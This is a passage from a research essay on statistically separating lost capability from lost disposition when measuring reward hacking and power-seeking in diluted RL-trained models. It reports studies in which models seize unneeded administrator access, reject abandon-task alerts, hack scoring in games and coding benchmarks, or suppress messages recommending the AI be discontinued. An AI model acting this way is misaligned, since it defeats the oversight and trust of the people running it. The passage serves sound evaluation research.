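An agent has an opportunity to seek power only when it can finish its task without extra access, could get extra access anyway, and would benefit from having it. If the task can't be done without the access, taking it isn't power-seeking, and if the access has no use, even a power-hungry agent has no reason to take it. Azarm and colleagues selected their tasks on this basis. In one, the agent must set up a server so that people can log in only with a cryptographic key. An agent that also adds its own key to the administrator account gains lasting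 access that the task didn't require. Adding the key takes one command, so even a considerably weakened model could probably do it.

Each of the seven models did a sequence of ten tasks ten times in each of four conditions, which varied the threat of termination and the mention of oversight. After correction for the judge's errors, power-seeking rates ranged from zero for Grok-4 Fast to 5.6% of tasks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check that the judge could recognize power-seeking, the study also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with prompts that told it to acquire privileges and to persist when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs. This is another form of the instructed condition, but only for Gemini, so it doesn't show whether Grok could have done the same.

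Even Gemini's 5.6% may not reflect a disposition to seek power. The model could see the names of upcoming tasks, and after finishing its assigned task it often started the next one without being asked, guessing from the name what to do. Azarm and colleagues regard some of this as hallucination. A diluted model that loses track of its instructions could score higher on power-seeking in the same way.

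The length of a run also affects the number of opportunities. Models sought power in 8.7% of the tasks that took them 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Long tasks are harder, but they also offer more chances to seek power. If dilution makes an agent give up sooner, its rate of power-seeking per task will probably fall.

Explicit choices are easier to count. *PropensityBench* gives the agent a forbidden tool and a safe one that works equally well, then puts the agent under growing pressure. Both tools take one call, so any agent that reaches the choice has a usable opportunity. Blandfort and Pawar also used tasks from τ²-bench in which the model works for an airline and a customer keeps demanding a change that company policy forbids. The booking software doesn't enforce the policy, so the model can make the change. Blandfort and Pawar count passing the customer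 to a human as no violation but record it separately, which is useful because a diluted model might hand over more customers out of confusion rather than respect for the policy.

These tests measure whether an agent exceeds its authority more than whether it gathers power. The same structure would measure power-seeking if the agent could choose between requesting temporary access and taking a permanent administrator password.

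Resisting correction is even simpler. In the SysAdmin runs, the agent sometimes received a message with a security code telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Ignoring an alert takes no special skill, so each one gives nearly any model a usable opportunity to resist. But the refusals are hard to interpret. Opus argued that the alerts were attempts at manipulation because they arrived as user messages, and Azarm and colleagues did not count refusals in the power-seeking score. A diluted model that obeyed more often might have become more willing to accept correction or just less suspicious.

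Models' answers about what they would do are easier to collect than records of what they do, but are weak evidence of behavior. EMERGE, for example, includes 67 questions about acquiring power among its items on anti-human sentiment. Across nine evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar found almost no correlation (0.04) between how often models predicted they would behave a certain way and how often they did. Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation only to 0.24. Models also predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general.

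### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p at each of n independent opportunities. The probability that it never does so is (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a diluted model could have cheated in all 1,000 runs but never did, its choice rate is probably below 0.3%. If it was able to use the exploit in only 50 of them, the limit is about 6%. As dilution removes more of the model's skill, clean records become more common but are weaker evidence of a low choice rate.

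Prominent results can also rest on small denominators. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more hacking on programming problems with ambiguous instructions than on clear ones, but only nine of its 154 problems were ambiguous. If a model attempted each of the nine once and never hacked, that result would still be compatible with a true hacking rate of up to 28%. *EvilGenie* also found that models that solved more problems generally hacked less, but it could not rule out that these models would hack on harder tasks than the benchmark contains.

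The formula assumes that opportunities are independent, but many are not. Grok-4 Fast did 400 tasks without power-seeking, which suggests an upper limit of 0.75% per task. But it did them in 40 sessions of ten, with everything from the session's earlier tasks still in its context. If it tends to seek power either throughout a session or not at all, there are only 40 independent observations, and up to about 7% of sessions could contain power-seeking. All the sessions also used the same ten tasks in the same order, so the result may not extend to other tasks or orders.

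Hacks cluster within runs as well. In Roth and colleagues' ten-game Wordle runs, the repeated hacking often began only after several games. Twenty such runs therefore contain much less information than 200 separate games. A standard correction divides the number of games by 1 + (m−1)·ρ, where m is the number of games per run and ρ measures how similar the games within a run are. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.8, the 200 games provide about as much information as 24 independent ones.

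The unit of counting matters as much as the sample size. Suppose a model plays 20 runs of ten games each. In 8 runs it first hacks in the fifth game and hacks in every game after that, and in the other 12 it never hacks. It has hacked in 40% of runs and in 24% of games (48 of 200). The rate at which it *starts* hacking is 5% per game, because there were 8 first hacks in the 160 games it began without having hacked earlier in the run.

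Roth and colleagues count a run as hacked if it contains at least one hack, which avoids counting a repeated hack many times. But longer runs have more chances to include a hack. If a diluted model often stops early, the rate of first hacks is a fairer comparison because it accounts for run length.

Real logs show similar differences. *BenchShield* (2026) identified 419 separate episodes of hacking in 456 agent runs, but only 314 runs had any, and 80 had more than one. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that any report of a hacking rate state the unit of analysis, the agent's opportunity to inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs and the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit. The report should also state whether the behavior continues once the loophole is closed. To put error bars on any of these rates, the evaluator should resample whole runs, not single games or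 actions.

### Hacks too rare to count

When a hack is too rare to appear in any affordable number of runs, an evaluator can try to estimate its probability indirectly. EleutherAI tested one way of doing this, importance sampling, on the GPT-OSS-20B checkpoints from its prefilling experiment. The method prefills the start of the model's reasoning and then corrects for how unlikely the model was to write that opening by itself. Each successful exploit counts as

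p(opening) / q(opening)

where p is the probability that the tested model would write the opening and q is the probability under the source that produced it. The estimate is the average over all attempts, with failures counting as zero. If 20% of attempts succeed and the tested model is a thousand times less likely than the source to write such openings, the estimated hacking rate is 0.02%.

EleutherAI compared these estimates with the rates it found by ordinary sampling, usually with 64 attempts per problem. The estimate was about 100,000 times too low at the first checkpoint and again at step 15, when the true rate was 0.45%. Later estimates were closer, although at step 76 the method gave an impossible probability of 1.4 when the true rate was 35%.

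The early estimates were so low mainly because the openings described an intention to exploit, while most of the early exploits were accidents.

The trend in the estimates was much more informative than their level. The slope over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the six cases in which a type of exploit later exceeded a 10% rate from the ten in which it didn't. EleutherAI admits that this was an easy test, because it mostly amounted to distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data.

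An evaluator could plot the same estimate against λ to see whether deliberate hacking becomes less likely even where no hacks occur. A falling curve would need checking, because the estimate will drop further below the true rate as λ falls if the diluted model hacks more often by accident or reasons in a style that makes the chosen openings less natural for it. It would be sensible to compare the estimates with direct counts at values of λ where hacks are common enough to count, and not to treat a tiny estimate as an upper limit where hacks are too rare for that comparison.

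## Statistical models that estimate capability and disposition together

However an evaluator counts hacks, each mixture yields a single rate, which isn't enough to determine two quantities. If the model notices an exploit in every task, the formula for the misbehavior rate simplifies to m = e·c, where e is the chance of executing an exploit and c is the choice rate. Suppose the RL model has e = 0.8 and c = 0.3, which gives a rate of 24%, and the diluted model's rate is 12%. The diluted model could have e = 0.4 and c = 0.3, or e = 0.8 and c = 0.15. Statisticians call e and c non-identifiable here because different values produce the same rate, so more runs would measure the 12% more precisely without favoring either explanation.

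To separate c from e, the evaluator needs a measurement that depends on only one of them. The instructed condition brings c close to 1, so the measurement is roughly e. When the exploit is one that any model can use, e is close to 1 and the measurement is roughly c.

Psychologists face the same problem when they see a person's answer but not the mental steps behind it. *From structure to sequence* describes a common tool, the multinomial processing tree, which gives each hidden step a probability and multiplies the probabilities along the path to a response. The formula m = e·c is a very small tree. These trees often have no unique solution without an extra assumption. For example, *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* sets the parameters for two kinds of statement equal, a constraint that earlier research had validated. The matching constraint in a λ sweep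 is that e has the same value with or without a request for the exploit in the prompt, which nobody seems to have validated for diluted models.

### Ability minus difficulty

Exploits differ in difficulty, so e needs a model of its own. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists use to analyze exams, supplies one:

P(success) = logistic(a(θ − b)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), with e here the constant 2.718…

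Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the probability of success rises with ability. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a = 1, the success rate is 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% when it is one unit below. Because ability and difficulty share a scale, the evaluator can compare models that attempted different items.

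The word "ability" can mislead, because θ describes behavior when the scored answers measure behavior. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted this curve to the answers of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe answer as a correct one. It also used shifts in θ to detect models that a system prompt had told to be as cautious as possible, although the prompt doesn't change the weights. Fitting the same curve to hacking rates across λ would give one number that mixes skill with inclination.

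They also found that a single number summarized safety poorly. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, and it took three factors to explain 77% of the variation between models. A λ sweep should likewise estimate the dispositions toward reward hacking and power-seeking separately.

Small samples are another problem. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the curve to half of their models, the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination had only 28% as much in the other half. Statistical priors that discourage extreme values raised this to 68%. A sweep might include only a dozen closely related mixtures, so it would need such priors or difficulty estimates from other models. Giving every exploit the same discrimination would also help, but that simplification was rejected on all eight benchmarks.

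### Why a propensity needs two edges

In IRT, more ability never lowers the predicted chance of a correct answer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that propensities work differently, because a model can have too much or too little of one. One of their items offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble has the highest expected value, at $15. A model that is too risk-seeking picks the $500 gamble, and one that is too risk-averse takes the $10. Only models with a risk aversion between −3 and 1 choose well on this item, where negative numbers mean risk-seeking.

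They describe the band with two logistic curves, one for each edge:

P(success) = A · logistic(a′(θ − b_l)) · logistic(a′(b_u − θ))

θ is now the model's propensity, and b_l and b_u are the lower and upper edges. In a narrow band, a plain product of two curves would peak well below 1. They therefore steepen the curves, with a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band, and rescale the result with A = 1/logistic(a′r)². Success is then certain at the middle of the band and has a probability of roughly 50% at its edges. In the example, with a = 1, a model at −1 always takes the $30 gamble, a model at 1 takes it 54% of the time, and a model at 2 only 17%. If one edge moves off to infinity, the formula turns back into the ordinary IRT curve.

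A single ideal point for each item would not be enough. A model can answer an arithmetic question whatever its attitude to risk, but some gambles require exact risk neutrality. The band of suitable risk attitudes is centered at zero for both kinds of item, so only its width distinguishes them.

Predicting whether a model hacks probably takes only one edge, since a stronger inclination should always mean more hacking. Predicting how well it does its job takes a second. An agent too unwilling to acquire access might never request a permission its task requires, while one too willing might take over the administrator account. Diluting the RL-trained weights could push an agent past the lower edge, and someone counting only power-seeking incidents would see just an improvement.

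To set the edges, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a rubric describing seven levels of each propensity, from −3 to +3. For each item, GPT-4.1 worked outward from zero and judged whether an agent at each level would still pick the unbiased option more than half the time. The last level that passed in each direction became the edge.

The test had 1,412 multiple-choice items covering four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to pronounce on things one doesn't know. The items were deliberately easy, so that a lack of capability wouldn't limit the results. Twelve models answered them with no system prompt and under seven prompts that asked for different levels of the propensity. For most combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the estimated and requested levels was at least 0.9.

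One exception was Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which followed the prompts for risk aversion and introversion only loosely (correlations of 0.41 and 0.30), while Qwen3-4B-Instruct followed them closely (0.92 and 0.94). Wu and colleagues' path runs between these two models, so a prompt that shifts disposition at one end of such a path may do little at the other. The estimates were also imprecise for some models with little bias, such as o1 without a prompt, whose introversion estimate was −0.94 with a standard error of 1.96. A diluted model's inclination could be just as hard to estimate if it had nearly vanished.

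### How much propensity adds to prediction

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested whether propensities help predict a model's successes and failures. They used 360 reading questions, half of which couldn't be answered from the accompanying passage. Nine models attempted the questions under prompts designed to induce low, neutral and high ultracrepidarianism. For each model and prompt, the researchers trained a standard machine-learning classifier to predict which questions the model would get right.

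The measure was AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. When the classifier used only the capabilities each question demanded, the average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.69. Adding the question's ultracrepidarianism band raised it by slightly less than 0.02. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensities raised AUROC by 0.019 when the classifier was tested on a benchmark it had not trained on, and by almost nothing otherwise.

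Capability and propensity together predict behavior a little better than capability alone. However, the classifiers use features of the questions and don't estimate a model's capability or propensity. The experiments also didn't involve mixed weights, reward hacking or power-seeking.

Romero and colleagues have since extended the method to a battery of 8,376 items covering 28 propensities. Three relate to power-seeking: need for power (seeking personal control), power as a value (treating status and control as desirable ends), and Machiavellianism. None covers reward hacking. The items are multiple-choice questions about hypothetical situations, so they could show which option a model picks but not whether an agent would take a password.

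Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to estimate any AI system's propensity. They checked whether GPT-5.1, working from the rubrics, recovered the target bands GPT-4o had used when writing the items. Both edges of the band matched exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level for 83.2%. Exact agreement was below 9% for items meant to separate a neutral model from a mildly biased one. Dilution could plausibly produce a small shift near neutral, where the battery's labels are least certain.

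### Which features of a situation change behavior

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, varied the situation a model faced and measured how its behavior changed. The study used 11 environments in which a model could do something humans would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that selects Slack messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the AI. In another, a spam filter could bury a security alert about an AI.

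They varied 12 features of these environments independently and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. Their regression was

log-odds of unsanctioned behavior = b + w₁ + … + w₁₂

where b is a separate baseline for each model in each environment, and each w is the effect of one feature's current setting. The fit is Bayesian, which means that it starts from broad prior assumptions and returns a range of plausible values for each effect.

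The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between that goal and what humans wanted, telling it not to act against human wishes, and telling it how independently to act. Of the significant effects of goals and goal conflicts, 92% went in the expected direction. Threats to the AI had less consistent effects. It mattered little whether humans would review the model's actions or whether the misbehavior would achieve its aim.

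The result for goals depends partly on four ambiguous environments. When Järviniemi and colleagues excluded them, the effects of goals shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. In one of the four, a user asked for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and recent Claude models often asked for clarification before sending it, which counted as unsanctioned.

Some apparent misbehavior was also incompetence. In one environment, models had to check transcripts for reward hacking before a deployment. In 7,107 of 7,118 runs, Llama 3.3 70B recommended going ahead with the deployment despite the hacking, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so in none of its 313 runs. Many models had often failed to read all the transcripts. The regression's baseline b includes both this kind of failure and any real willingness to hide hacking, so a change in b across λ would not show which of the two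 had changed.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend studying how behavior changes with the situation rather than comparing absolute rates. This helps here because e cancels from the ratio of the rates for two prompts at the same λ. However, their regression estimates an odds ratio, from which e does not cancel. Suppose a prompt doubles c from 0.2 to 0.4 in two models, one with e = 0.9 and the other with e = 0.3. The first model's rate rises from 18% to 36%, multiplying the odds by 2.6, and the second's rises from 6% to 12%, multiplying them by 2.1. In the regression, the weaker model would appear to respond less to the prompt, although c changed identically in both.

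Järviniemi and colleagues also warn about circular analysis. Unsanctioned behavior was so rare in their early environments that they had to revise the environments until some appeared. If a developer revised tasks until the RL model cheated and then tested the diluted model on them, the diluted model would tend to cheat less just because the developer had tuned the tasks to the RL model. The researchers reduced this bias by testing their revisions on randomly chosen models and settings. In a sweep, the developer could test revisions at randomly chosen values of λ.

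### A joint model for a λ sweep

No published study appears to have fitted a joint model of ability and choice to mixed weights. The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It combines the instructed and ordinary conditions. For exploit i:

instructed success rate: e_i(λ) = logistic(ability(λ) − difficulty_i)

ordinary success rate: m_i(λ) = e_i(λ) · c(λ)

Each exploit keeps the same difficulty throughout the sweep, while each mixture has its own ability and choice rate. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would not change the model's predictions, so the evaluator fixes the scale by setting the average difficulty to zero. The table uses an easy exploit with difficulty −1 and a hard one with difficulty 1.

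| Model | Ability | c | Instructed success (easy, hard) | Ordinary success (easy, hard) | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL model | 2 | 0.40 | 95%, 73% | 38%, 29% | 34% |
| Diluted model that lost skill | 0 | 0.40 | 73%, 27% | 29%, 11% | 20% |
| Diluted model that lost inclination | 2 | 0.24 | 95%, 73% | 23%, 18% | 20% |

Both diluted models have an average hacking rate of 20%, but their instructed rates are very different. The parameter c(λ) distinguishes lost skill from lost disposition. If c(λ) stays level as λ falls, lost skill explains the drop in hacking. If c(λ) also falls, the model has become less likely to choose exploits it could carry out. However, c(λ) also falls when the model gets worse at noticing flaws, so that ability needs a separate test.

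The ordinary rates alone are only weak evidence of lost skill. They fell much more on hard exploits than on easy ones in the model that lost skill, but they would do the same in a model that had become reluctant to attempt hard exploits. The evaluator can allow for this by giving each exploit its own choice rate, which requires more runs.

Fitting both conditions together also shows when the data are too weak to distinguish lost capability from lost disposition. Suppose a mixture succeeds in 50 of 100 instructed runs and 10 of 100 ordinary ones. The estimate of c is 0.20, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.37. If the counts are 5 and 1 instead, the estimate is still 0.20, but the interval runs from about 0.02 to the maximum of 1. At low λ, a model may have too little skill left for these exploits to be a practical measure of its disposition.

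### When the instruction also changes effort

The joint model assumes that an instruction to cheat changes whether the model tries the exploit but not how hard it tries. If the instruction also raises effort, the instructed rate overstates how well the model would cheat unprompted, and the estimate of c is too low. The same bias at every λ would do little harm to the comparison. But suppose that both models choose the exploit 40% of the time, and that without the instruction, the RL model reaches 80% of its instructed success rate when it tries, while the diluted model reaches only 40%. The estimates of c would be 32% and 16%, so dilution would seem to have halved an inclination that it had not changed. (Goal-directedness, the ratio of actual to achievable results, would be misleading here for the same reason.)

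Effort can also change success unpredictably. According to *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), a higher effort setting sometimes makes agents reason more between roughly the same actions, but on SWE-bench Verified it makes them take more turns. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, raising effort from low to high helped five of ten models and left four unchanged. The other model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from a 13.5% pass rate to 3.0% because repetitive reasoning used up its limit of 20 steps.

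An evaluator should therefore use the same effort setting and step limit in both conditions and log the turns and tokens. The evaluator can also test the assumption directly by checking whether, for each exploit, attempts in ordinary runs succeed about as often as instructed ones. If they succeed much less often, the assumption has failed.

### Adjusting for a capability score

A simpler approach would be to regress misbehavior on λ and a capability score, and treat the coefficient of λ as the effect on disposition. But capability and λ often fall together within one sweep, which makes their effects hard to separate. A more basic problem is that dilution itself changes the capability score.

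*Methods in causal inference. Part 4* warns against adjusting for anything that the treatment may have changed, even in a randomized experiment. One of its examples is the common practice of excluding participants who fail an attention check.

Evaluators can easily make the same mistake with diluted models. Suppose that an RL model and a diluted model each reason at length in half of their runs, and that both cheat in 40% of those runs and 10% of the others. Each cheats 25% of the time overall, so dilution has had no effect on cheating. Now suppose the evaluator controls for competence by keeping only the runs in which the model passed a warm-up problem. The RL model always passes, so its rate stays at 25%. The diluted model passes only when it reasons at length, so its rate rises to 40%, and dilution appears to increase cheating.

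With other numbers, the error could be in the opposite direction. *Not always towards the null* shows that adjusting for a variable through which a treatment acts can shrink the estimated effect, exaggerate it or reverse its sign.

A general score may also measure the wrong skill. Across the models in *PropensityBench*, the correlation between safety and LMArena rating, a measure of general language ability, was only about 0.10. EMERGE's flag for large capability drops uses such scores more safely, because it marks a result as doubtful without trying to correct it. The joint model instead measures success on the exploits themselves and specifies how the ordinary rate depends on that success.

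### Two checks with known manipulations

Before relying on c(λ), an evaluator can make a change whose effect is roughly known and check that the right parameter moves. A stricter prompt should mainly affect disposition, as ImpossibleBench's prompts did. If only the ordinary prompt changes, a stable ability estimate doesn't show this, because that estimate comes mostly from the instructed runs. The evaluator can instead check whether ordinary success falls by the same factor on every exploit. If a strict prompt halves the RL model's choice rate in the example, its success should fall from 38% to 19% on the easy exploit and from 29% to 15% on the hard one. If success on the hard exploit fell to 5%, the prompt would probably also have reduced effort or made the model especially unwilling to use hard exploits.

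The evaluator should run this check at several values of λ, because closely related models can respond very differently to the same prompt, as the two Qwen models did. If the prompt has no effect on a mixture, that isn't necessarily evidence against the joint model, since the mixture may just follow prompts poorly.

For the other check, the evaluator gives the RL model fewer tokens or tool calls in both conditions. This should lower its ability and leave c unchanged. If the limit cuts ability from 2 to 0, the results should match the table's row for the diluted model that lost skill, with ordinary success rates of 29% and 11%. An estimate of c well below 0.40 would mean that the joint model was misclassifying lost capability as a change in disposition.

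A limit can also change disposition, particularly if the model knows about it. *PropensityBench* uses shorter deadlines and rising tool costs to put pressure on models. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that begin to discount safety constraints as their options and resources run out. The evaluator should therefore enforce the limit in software without announcing it. This check works best on tasks with no honest solution, because the limit can't block honest work on them.

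A little evidence suggests that changing a model's reasoning budget can leave its rule-following unchanged. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) compared low and maximum effort in two versions of GPT-5.6. Neither version used a forbidden tool in any of 840 runs. With 95% confidence, the rates of forbidden tool use at the two effort levels differ by at most 4.3 percentage points for one version and 6.4 for the other. But because there were no violations, the experiment could not show whether effort changes the behavior of a model that does break rules.

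If c changes when the limit tightens, the evaluator can repeat the check with the limit announced. A much larger change would suggest that the limit puts pressure on the model being tested. If the change is about the same, the joint statistical model is more likely at fault, for example because it assumes the same choice rate for easy and hard exploits.
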